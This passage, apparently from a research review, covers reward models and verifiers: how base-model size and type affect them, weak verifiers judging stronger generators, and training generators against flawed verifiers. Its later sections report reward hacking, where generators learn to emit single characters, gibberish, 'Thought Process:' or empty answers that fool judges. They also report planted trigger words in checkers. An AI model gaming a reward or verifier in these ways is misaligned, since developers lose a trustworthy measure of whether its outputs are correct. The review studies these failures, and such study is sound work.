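|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 from chat models (7, 14, 32 billion) | RM-Bench mathematics | 67.0 | 75.4 | 80.2 |
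| RM-R1 from chat models | RM-Bench code | 54.6 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| RM-R1 from reasoning models (7, 14, 32 billion) | RM-Bench mathematics | 83.9 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| RM-R1 from reasoning models | RM-Bench code | 56.2 | 69.5 | 74.1 |
| CodeScaler (1.7, 4, 8 billion) | RM-Bench code | 73.1 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| CodeScaler | best of eight, average of four coding tests | 38.2 | 39.8 | 44.2 |

Accuracy rises with size in every row, but the type of base model could matter more than its size. In mathematics, the smallest RM-R1 model with a reasoning base beat the largest one with a chat base, 83.9% to 80.2%. In code, however, it scored 10.6 points lower than the same chat-based model. A base model's reputation in mathematics is therefore not a sound basis for shortlisting it for code.

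Training also seems to widen the gap between small and large models. Chen and colleagues found that the relative improvement from their training grew roughly linearly with the size of the chat model. They extended the line to 3 and 72 billion parameters, but they fitted it to only three data points, so the predictions are little more than guesses. Zhu and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. Training on programs raised the code score of the Skywork models by 0.8 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.9 at 4 billion and 3.3 at 8 billion. These results suggest that labelled data can't replace solving ability, because if it could, the weakest models should have gained the most.

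*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that adds a stage of pretraining before the reward model is trained on human preferences. In this stage, the model takes a prompt and two responses, and learns to give a higher score when both responses come from the same language model than when they come from different ones. Developers then fine-tune it on human rankings and use it to score how close an answer is to a reference answer.

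The researchers trained five such models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted a power law:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers the error on new examples of the pretraining task by about 9%. The curve relating error to model size fits very well (R² = 0.989), but the pretraining task is to recognise whether two responses have the same author, which is very different from recognising a correct proof. On science and mathematics questions, the fine-tuned versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters chose the preferred response about 80% and 81% of the time, respectively. Both had access to a reference answer, which may be one reason the larger model did only slightly better.

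Chen and colleagues averaged three tests and found that two larger scalar reward models scored lower than smaller ones from the same developer. InternLM2's models were nearly equal, with 73.9% for the one with 7 billion parameters and 73.6% for the one with 20 billion. On RM-Bench, the smaller model led by 4.6 points in mathematics and the larger one led by 7.0 in code. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.5% and its 27-billion-parameter model 73.8%, but this pair can't isolate the effect of size because one is built from Llama and the other from Gemma.

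Much larger scalar models don't do well on these subjects either. Nvidia's Nemotron reward model, with 340 billion parameters, scored 59.8% in RM-Bench mathematics, well below the 71.4% scored by InternLM2's small model. Poor training data could easily keep a strong base model from becoming a good reward model. Chen and colleagues checked a popular public preference dataset from Skywork and found that in about 30% of it, mostly mathematics and code, the rejected responses always contained a formatting marker that the accepted ones never did. A model can get all of these pairs right by detecting the marker, without learning any mathematics from them.

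### Where training seems to close the gap

The best evidence that training can make up for a weak base model comes from JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues tested five scalar reward models built on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The reward models all scored between 59.4% and 64.3%, and the smallest did as well as one with 7 billion parameters, whereas models prompted to judge scored from 33% to 81%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the reward models scored so similarly because they were trained on similar public data, and that the quality of this data matters more than model size.

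The narrow range of overall scores is weaker evidence than it looks that the five models are equally good. With 350 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the test can barely distinguish the best model from the worst. Four of the five scored exactly 50% on the 42 coding pairs. If all five were guessing independently, four would get exactly that score about once in a thousand tries. The models may share a bias, or something in the evaluation may have forced the result. The coding pairs therefore narrow the range of overall scores without showing that the models are equally good. Scores in mathematics varied more widely, from 64.3% to 83.9%.

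Skywork's reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 62.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 40.9% when prompted. Tan and colleagues conclude from this gap that a specialised verifier made from a weak model can judge a stronger one.

The two-order scoring rule makes that gap unreliable, because only the prompted judge can lose credit for changing its verdict when the order of the responses is swapped. If all of the prompted Llama's failures were of this kind, its average accuracy over the two orders would be about 70%, higher than the reward model's. It probably made many consistent mistakes too, so its true average is likely lower, but we can't tell by how much from the published scores.

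Skywork fine-tuned the same Llama model to compare two responses. This judge allows a fairer comparison because the same rule applies to both it and the prompted model. Skywork also fine-tuned a judge from Llama-3.1-70B, which shows how training changes the gap between a weak and a strong base model.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned |
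|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 38.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| Reasoning | 45.9 | 54.1 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics | 44.6 | 73.2 | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| Coding | 33.3 | 33.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Overall | 40.9 | 53.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 |

Training added 12.6 points to the smaller model and 5.1 to the larger one, so the gap between them fell from 11.4 points to 4.0. In mathematics, the gap disappeared. This is the opposite of what happened with RM-R1 and CodeScaler, and is evidence that a weak base can catch up in some subjects. In coding, training did not improve the smaller model, which stayed 14 points behind.

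Weaker models may be catching up partly by becoming more consistent. A judge that learns to give the same verdict in both orders scores higher under this rule even if it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and weaker models may have more to gain from this. Publishing the judges' accuracy in each order separately would show how much of the gain comes from better judgment. There are also only 56 mathematics pairs.

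Fine-tuning did not always produce a good judge. Tan and colleagues tested three versions of JudgeLM, an older fine-tuned judge. The versions with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters scored 25.1%, 26.9% and 35.7% respectively, all below the prompted Llama-3.1-8B. Tan and colleagues note that the preference data used to train such judges often lacks hard examples, so it does little to improve their reasoning.

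### How to choose

Most of the base models in these experiments are now at least two years old. For a project starting in late 2026, the experiments are more useful as a guide to how to search for a base model than as a reason to pick one of the winners.

The first step is to shortlist candidates by how well they solve problems in the target domain. General leaderboards and parameter counts are poor substitutes, as the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B and the reasoning-based RM-R1 models show. One attempt at each of 500 problems is enough for this step, since the average pass rate then has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The problems should resemble those the reward model will face and be hard enough that even the best candidates fail some.

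It is sensible to consider eight to ten candidates, because the top five models on a single benchmark include few of the best base models. The candidates should come from several model families. If a developer has also published a version of a model whose training ended after supervised fine-tuning, that version is worth including alongside the finished model. For a generative reward model, the list should also include at least one model trained to reason at length.

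The next step is to train a small pilot from each candidate on the same data. Ahrabian and colleagues spent about 4,500 GPU-hours on 40 models, two training methods and ten learning rates, or less than six GPU-hours per run. Each candidate needs its own learning-rate search, or the comparison will favour models that suit the common setting. Repeating the best run with a different random seed shows how much of the difference between candidates is noise. This repetition matters most with Bradley–Terry training, which Ahrabian and colleagues found to be unstable.

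The pilot data should contain right and wrong answers from the target domain, and someone should check it for shortcuts like Skywork's formatting marker. A program should be labeled correct only if it passes all its tests. When Zhu and colleagues instead counted a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests, the resulting reward model chose slightly worse programs than one trained with the strict labels (42.4% correct against 42.9%). Larger models may gain more from training, so a small pilot can underrate them. The two or three best candidates should therefore go through a second round with more data before the final choice.

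The last step is to test the pilots on answers from the generator whose output the reward model will judge, because public tests can rank reward models in the wrong order. On RM-Bench's code questions, the 4-billion-parameter CodeScaler model beat Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model by 76.3% to 73.6%. But when both had to choose the best of eight programs from the same generator, Skywork's model did better, by 41.2% to 39.8%.

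A reasonable test has about 1,000 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. If two reward models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of 3 points is probably real. With JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and a gap of 3 could easily be chance. The results should also be split by difficulty.

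Looking at what a reward model's mistakes have in common also helps. Zhu and colleagues found that the wrong programs their reward model ranked first were on average 28% longer than the correct programs it ranked first. In one case it gave 3.9 to a short, correct solution and 7.5 to a wrong one more than twice as long. A candidate with a slightly lower overall score and no such bias may be the better choice, especially if the generator will train against the reward model and can learn to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

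Finally, the untrained base model should be prompted to act as a judge and scored on the same test, with its accuracy averaged over both orders of the answers. If the pilot reward model does no better, the training data has added nothing, and changing the base model is unlikely to be the best remedy. Even a good result on all these tests shows only that the reward model can rank fixed answers. POLAR's two versions were almost equally accurate on preference tests, but generators trained with the larger one were better.

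## Picking the best answer from a generator stronger than the verifier

A verifier that works well with one generator can help very little with a better one. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to mathematics problems but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. A better generator makes fewer mistakes, and they are harder for the verifier to detect.

### Why better generators' mistakes are harder to catch

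Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so their wrong answers might be harder to judge only because the problems are harder. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by using only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and taking one wrong answer from each generator for each problem. Nearly all fifteen verifiers still rejected a smaller share of wrong answers (a lower TNR) as the generators improved, and this held in all three subjects. The TNR also fell when the verifiers were Qwen3 models reasoning at length, or the much larger Qwen3-235B. The share of right answers accepted (the TPR) rose slightly, approaching 100% for the strongest generators.

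The drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect of the generator's ability. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. But the trend appeared with verifiers from several families, so resemblance can't be the main cause. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If the official answer is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as a mistake, and so does the verifier's decision to accept it.

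Zhou and colleagues think wrong answers from weak generators are easy to detect because they contain surface errors, while strong generators make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Better generators had such errors in a smaller share of their wrong answers. A verifier can catch a contradiction or a missing answer without being able to solve the problem, so when the generator improves, a verifier that is weak at solving problems finds fewer wrong answers with errors it can easily catch.

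This evidence is suggestive, but GPT-4.1-mini is itself a fixed judge and may miss more errors from stronger generators. The trend also doesn't show that surface errors caused the verifiers to reject answers. A more direct test would take wrong answers from a single generator and compare the verdicts on those with and without surface errors.

Programming tests provide better evidence that the mistakes themselves change. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) treated the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth. Across 17 generators, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Test results don't depend on a program's style or on a verifier's own attempt at the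 problem, so GPT-4o's wrong programs must have been closer to correct.

A stronger generator's wrong answers pass a reward model more often partly because of where the developer sets the passing threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on 500 competition problems. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of 19 reward models. When he reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, this held for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had scored the larger model's right and wrong answers higher, but they separated right from wrong about as well for both generators.

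The same could be true of some of the verifiers Zhou and colleagues tested, since those verifiers accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. They gave verdicts without scores, so there was no threshold to adjust. Someone using a prompted judge could get a score by asking for several verdicts on each answer and counting how many are "correct", then set a stricter threshold for a stronger generator.

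When Song and colleagues paired pretrained models as generators and verifiers, filtering with a fixed verifier helped stronger generators less, which fits this trend. But they measured absolute improvement, which shrinks anyway when a generator has fewer mistakes to fix, so this is weaker evidence than rejection rates. They also warn that a small verifier cannot be relied on to improve a larger generator's answers at all.

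### What the verifier adds

To see how much the two rejection rates matter when selecting answers, suppose one generator is right 40% of the time and another 80%, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers from either. These three figures are assumptions, and so is treating all problems as equally hard. Zhou and colleagues measured the rejection rates of 68% and 17%. The middle row is a hypothetical case in which the verifier rejects the better generator's wrong answers as often as the weaker one's.

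| Generator right | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right | Gain (points) | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 65.2% | 25.2 | 42% |
| 80% | 68% (hypothetical) | 91.8% | 11.8 | 59% |
| 80% | 17% | 81.3% | 1.3 | 6% |

In the first row, 40 of every 100 answers are right. The verifier accepts 36 of those and about 19 of the 60 wrong ones, so 36 of the 55 accepted answers are right. In the last row, the verifier accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and about 17 of the 20 wrong ones, so the share of right answers rises only from 80% to about 81%.

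The gain would have fallen from 25 points to 12 even if the verifier had still rejected the same share of wrong answers, because the stronger generator has less room to improve. It falls further, from 12 points to 1, because the verifier misses more of the stronger generator's mistakes. Assuming that the verifier accepts more than 90% of the stronger generator's right answers changes the result only a little. At 98%, which may be more realistic, the gain in the last row would be 2.5 points, or 13% of the possible improvement.

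The stronger generator still gives better final answers. It is right 80% of the time without a verifier, compared with 65% for the weaker generator after filtering. The verifier would have to reject 85% of the weaker generator's wrong answers to raise its filtered accuracy to 80%.

### When a weak verifier is as good as a strong one

Zhou and colleagues found GPT-4o only slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B as a filter on the easiest and hardest problems and with strong generators. Neither verifier helped much in these cases, so the small gap between them is a poor reason to use the weaker one. On the logic and science questions, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o. GPT-4o had slightly higher balanced accuracy only because it accepted more of the right answers.

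Both verifiers are mediocre chat models from 2024, so their equally poor results with strong generators may not apply to better verifiers. GPT-5, for example, rejected 79% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, all written by leading models of 2025.

Someone choosing between a cheap verifier and an expensive one can compare them on a small labelled sample. Zhou and colleagues calculated both verifiers' balanced accuracy on half of the problems, then used each to filter answers to the other half. On the hardest problems, the balanced accuracies were close, and the answers GPT-4o kept were only slightly better. On somewhat easier problems, GPT-4o was clearly better on both measures. If the two verifiers are close, it is worth checking whether either improves the answers enough to justify running it.

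### Pairing a weak generator with a strong verifier

The opposite arrangement uses the stronger model to check the weaker one's work. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from two Gemma-2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 181 mathematics problems that the fifteen models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average. Filtering reduced the larger generator's lead from 10.3 points to 2.5, because GPT-4o rejected more of the smaller model's mistakes than of the larger one's.

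Some of that narrowing would happen even if GPT-4o detected both models' mistakes equally well, because the weaker generator has more mistakes to remove. Suppose two generators are right 70% and 80% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones from both. After filtering, 84% and 90% of the remaining answers are right, so the gap falls from 10 points to 6, a 40% reduction. Over all the problems in each subject, filtering usually closed about as much of the gap between a weak and a strong generator, 30% to 50%. This suggests that the Gemma pair was an unusually favourable case.

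A weak generator with a strong verifier can also take less compute than having the strong model write the answers. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its solutions, while GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time when it solved the problems itself. GPT-4o used 193 tokens per verdict and 482 per solution. The saving is smaller than this difference, because the 193 tokens can't include reading Qwen3-4B's solutions, which averaged 551 tokens. The two models' own accuracies were also only 1.4 points apart, so the verifier had a small gap to close.

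Early evidence suggested that if only one of the two models can be large, it should be the generator. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately on grade-school math problems. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggested that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell a generator's solutions apart, rather than checking them thoroughly. If so, the extra ability of a larger verifier would help little.

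That suggestion isn't needed to explain their result, because they compared the final accuracy of the two pairs, and a large generator is more accurate to begin with. In the worked example, the stronger generator also finishes ahead, 81% to 65%, even though the verifier adds almost nothing to its accuracy. The comparison therefore shows which model to make larger, but it doesn't show that small verifiers are good at catching large generators' mistakes. Their verifiers were also trained on labelled solutions to similar problems, unlike the prompted models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

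### The ceiling on repeated sampling

More samples can't make up for a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If A is the share of the generator's answers that the verifier accepts, then on problems of equal difficulty

success = precision · [ 1 − (1 − A)^N ]

The second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N answers, approaches 1 as N grows. The success rate therefore rises towards the precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) but never exceeds it.

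With the weaker generator from the example, the system succeeds 36% of the time when it draws one sample. This is below the 40% success rate without a verifier because a rejected answer counts as a failure. The success rate rises to 63% with four samples and reaches its ceiling of 65% with ten. A perfect verifier would find a right answer among ten samples more than 99% of the time. With the stronger generator, the success rate comes within a percentage point of its 81% ceiling after three samples.

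Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, grows more slowly with extra samples because real problems vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B is right in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 MATH problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten samples would include a right answer 96% of the time, but Iyengar found that they did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of samples, coverage reached 98%, but choosing the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

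*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that this gap arises because coverage depends only on whether the generator can ever produce the right answer, while a majority vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one. High coverage is therefore of little practical use without a verifier that can pick out the rare right answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most analyses of best-of-N assume an accurate verifier, which rarely exists in practice.

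Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak generator could match a strong one by sampling programs until one passed the verifier, which was the original HumanEval tests. They used the extended HumanEval tests to judge whether that program was correct. Many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

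Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar found that tests miss a larger share of GPT-4o's mistakes. Both can be true because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues counted wrong programs as a share of those that passed, and Iyengar counted passing programs as a share of those that were wrong. Suppose the tests pass every right program, and wrong programs pass at the lowest and highest rates Iyengar measured, 1.5% for a weak generator and 31% for a strong one. If the weak generator is right 10% of the time, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If the strong one is right 90% of the time, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong, because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

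If submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting none, extra samples can do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and applied a penalty for each wrong one that passed the verifier. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even with no penalty for sampling. The generators solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. The best number varied widely between models and was much higher for some of them when the penalty was low.

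Accuracy from choosing the highest-scoring answer has a different limit, which depends on how many of the very highest-scoring answers are right. If the verifier gives its top scores to a few unusual wrong answers, drawing more samples raises the chance of picking one. Cobbe and colleagues' results with a 6-billion-parameter verifier improved up to 400 samples per problem and then declined, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

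Taking the highest-scoring answer works better on some tasks, and choosing among accepted answers works better on others. On the 500 competition problems, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that language-model judges accepted. On graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for choosing among answers accepted by a single judge. Adding more judges may not raise the maximum accuracy either, since a third of the wrong answers to the competition problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

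The best threshold also depends on how many answers can be sampled per problem. Iyengar used a language model to filter fixes that an AI agent had written for real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded some correct fixes and there was no second attempt. His method, which estimates error rates from a labelled pilot, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. The pilot has to use answers from the generator that will be deployed, so replacing that generator with a better one means running the pilot again.

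## Training a generator with a reward model built on a weaker model

A verifier that doesn't help when choosing among a generator's answers can do lasting damage when used to train the generator, because the mistakes it has to catch change as the generator trains.

### If the error rates stayed fixed

If every accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, the expected reward is just the share of answers that the verifier accepts. For a generator that is right with probability p,

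expected reward = FPR + p (TPR − FPR)

With fixed error rates, the generator can raise its expected reward only by changing its accuracy p, and if TPR exceeds FPR, it has to get more answers right. TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index or J, is the extra reward per unit of accuracy, and it is 1 for a perfect verifier. The judge rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both, its J would be 0.58 for the weak generator and 0.07 for the strong one. Raising accuracy by 10 points would then raise the expected reward by 5.8 points for the weak generator and 0.7 for the strong one.

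*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies this to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm for reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The average gap between the normalised rewards of right and wrong answers is then J / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the expected reward. On a problem that the generator solves half the time, the gap is 2.0 with a perfect verifier, 1.19 with a J of 0.58 and 0.20 with a J of 0.07. The division makes up for some of the weak signal, but the verifier with a J of 0.07 would accept all eight answers in a group of independent samples 31% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal.

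In this theory, training eventually leads the model to give mostly right answers if J is positive and mostly wrong answers if J is negative. Random errors in the reward only slow the training down as long as J stays positive. Rad and colleagues tested this by flipping rewards at random while they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

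Slower training still produces a worse generator when the training budget is limited. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a final score of 20.8 with clean rewards in these experiments. With a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. The effect of reward errors also depends on the generator. In work by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4.

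### How training finds a verifier's mistakes

The theory treats all wrong answers alike, but real verifiers accept some kinds far more often than others. The false positive rate (FPR) is an average over the kinds of wrong answers the generator produces, so it changes when the generator changes.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of ordinary wrong answers, and every answer that contains a certain odd phrase. Before training, half of the generator's answers are right, and one in a thousand is a wrong answer with the phrase. Suppose also that each unit of training multiplies the probability of an answer by e^r, where r is its average reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

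| Units of training | Right answers | FPR | J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 99% | 87% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 62 | 50% | 100% | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2% | 100% | −0.10 | 1.00 |

At first, training removes the ordinary wrong answers and accuracy climbs to 99%. By then, most of the remaining wrong answers contain the phrase. J falls to zero, accuracy peaks, and wrong answers containing the phrase then slowly replace the right ones. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the fall in accuracy. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may change in this way, in which case their equation gives only the direction of training at each moment.

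The generator learns to use the phrase because the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts right answers. This happens more easily when the verifier is weak at solving problems, because it then rejects many right answers to hard problems. If the generator never solves a problem, there are no right answers to compete with, and any wrong answer that the verifier tends to accept will become more common. The trick could also be a confident argument that skips the difficult step, if the verifier can't follow a proof.

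Experiments with deliberately planted flaws gave results much like this example. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made a checker for arithmetic tasks accept wrong answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the keyword "python", accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because correct answers received more reward.

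Generators also learn to exploit reward model flaws that nobody planted. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which the same survey covers, 94% of a generator's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of training on MATH ten times, and five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Some natural mistakes in a reward do not spread during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares training on programming problems with incomplete tests and with stricter ones. The incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. In two of the three model families, the share of wrong programs that passed stayed flat during training. One possible reason is that tests normally pass every right program, so a wrong program can earn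 as much reward as a right one but not more. With a judge that rejects a tenth of right answers, a wrong answer can earn more than a right one.

### Accurate verifiers that failed in training

Researchers usually choose a verifier by its static accuracy, which can be misleading. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained the pretrained-only version of Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. All their verifiers received the reference answer, so they had to recognise equivalent answers rather than solve the problems. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a language model then checked only the answers the program had rejected.

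The generator's best average accuracy over six benchmarks was 55.0% with the program alone. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as a verifier raised it to 57.3%. A verifier with about a fifth of the generator's parameters was therefore good enough to help, at least when it was given the reference answer.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. On a fixed test set, the share of right answers that it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But the generator trained with it scored only 55.6%, less than the one trained with the untuned version. To see why, they had GPT-4o grade a sample of the generator's answers at each checkpoint. After about 450 training iterations, the verifier's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell. The generator had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening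 brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

The researchers turned these exploits into a test with 13 kinds of fake answer. Fine-tuning had made the small verifier easier to fool with misleading opening phrases, which succeeded 21.7% of the time before it and 35.0% after. General-purpose models with 32 to 72 billion parameters were mostly harder to fool, but mathematical training made them more vulnerable. On average, fake answers fooled Qwen2.5-72B 1.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-72B 12.0% of the time. A developer who chooses a base model for its mathematical ability may therefore get a judge that is easier to fool.

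Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, even with half a billion parameters. When Huang and colleagues trained a generator with a 3-billion-parameter verifier of this type, the verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. This protection may depend on having a reference answer, because a verifier without one may need to reason before it can judge.

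The untuned DeepSeek model was not hacked during the training run, yet it accepted a fake answer made of empty symbols 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a verifier that isn't hacked when training one generator could still be hacked when training a stronger one.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared three verifiers as the reward for training the same generator, the pretrained-only Qwen3-4B. These verifiers also saw the reference answer. They were math-verify, a rule-based program; general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to compare answers; and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers prompted without further training. They ran the comparison on two training sets, one with mostly short numerical answers and one, the Principia Collection,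 with answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. The table shows the generator's average accuracy after training. Before training, it was 13.3%.

| Verifier used as the reward | Mostly numerical answers | Complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered when answers were easy to compare. When they were not, general-verifier left the generator worse than before training. Yet on a set of difficult comparisons, it had agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, against 95% for GPT-OSS-120B and only 6% for math-verify. (That set contains only cases where math-verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3, so math-verify is much more accurate than this in general.)

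Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. The kind of mistake a verifier makes probably matters as much as how many it makes. Rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting right answers, and a generator can't exploit that mistake. General-verifier was one of the models Huang and colleagues found easy to fool, and fake explanations fooled it 28.5% of the time. Reward hacking would explain why the generator's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, though the drop alone doesn't prove that hacking occurred.

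Two facts make the comparison less clear-cut. GPT-OSS-120B had written the reference answers in the Principia Collection, so it was grading the generator's answers against its own. And in a smaller experiment by the same researchers, training a Qwen3-1.7B chat model on 3,000 problems with general-verifier raised the model's accuracy in mathematics competitions from 35.2% to 37.7%.

### Larger and smaller judges in creative writing

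*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the sizes of both the judge and the generator. The task was creative writing, and another learned judge evaluated the results, so the study shows how highly a model rated the generators' output, not how often that output was correct.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, using votes to decide which story was better. This reference judge, which they call Gold, agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled further pairs as training data for smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version of each judge with supervised fine-tuning to give only a verdict, and another with reinforcement learning to reason before its verdict.

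The researchers used these judges to train generators with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A generator wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the generator more likely to write stories like the chosen one. Gold compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

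Generators generally did better when trained with larger judges, even when the judge was already larger than the generator. For a 4-billion-parameter generator trained with verdict-only judges, the average of its five best ratings was 1467 with a judge of the same size, 1513 with the 8-billion judge and 1630 with the 14-billion one. Ratings rose less regularly with the size of the reasoning judges, and were slightly higher with the 8-billion judge than with the 14-billion one (1488 against 1437). A formula fitted to all the runs gives a gain of 136 points for each doubling of a verdict-only judge's size and 176 for each doubling of the generator's size. These estimates are rough because six coefficients were fitted to only 16 runs.

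A judge smaller than the generator could work well. The highest-rated combination, at 1645, was an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only verdicts. But with a 4-billion reasoning judge, the 8-billion generator peaked after about 130 steps and then got worse. The 4-billion generator peaked around step 320, and the two smaller generators peaked near the end of the run. Stronger generators may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish that this caused the earlier peaks.

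Training with a more accurate judge often produced a worse generator. On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judge agreed with Gold more often than the verdict-only judge at every size. Yet training with the verdict-only judge produced the better generator in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 points at the peak. Similarly, of two versions saved from the same training run of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the earlier one, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better generator than the later one, with 82.3%.

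In another run, the generator's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460 according to the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that was training it, but fell from 803 to 501 according to Gold. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. Gold would have preferred the step-320 generator's stories to the step-460 generator's about 85% of the time.

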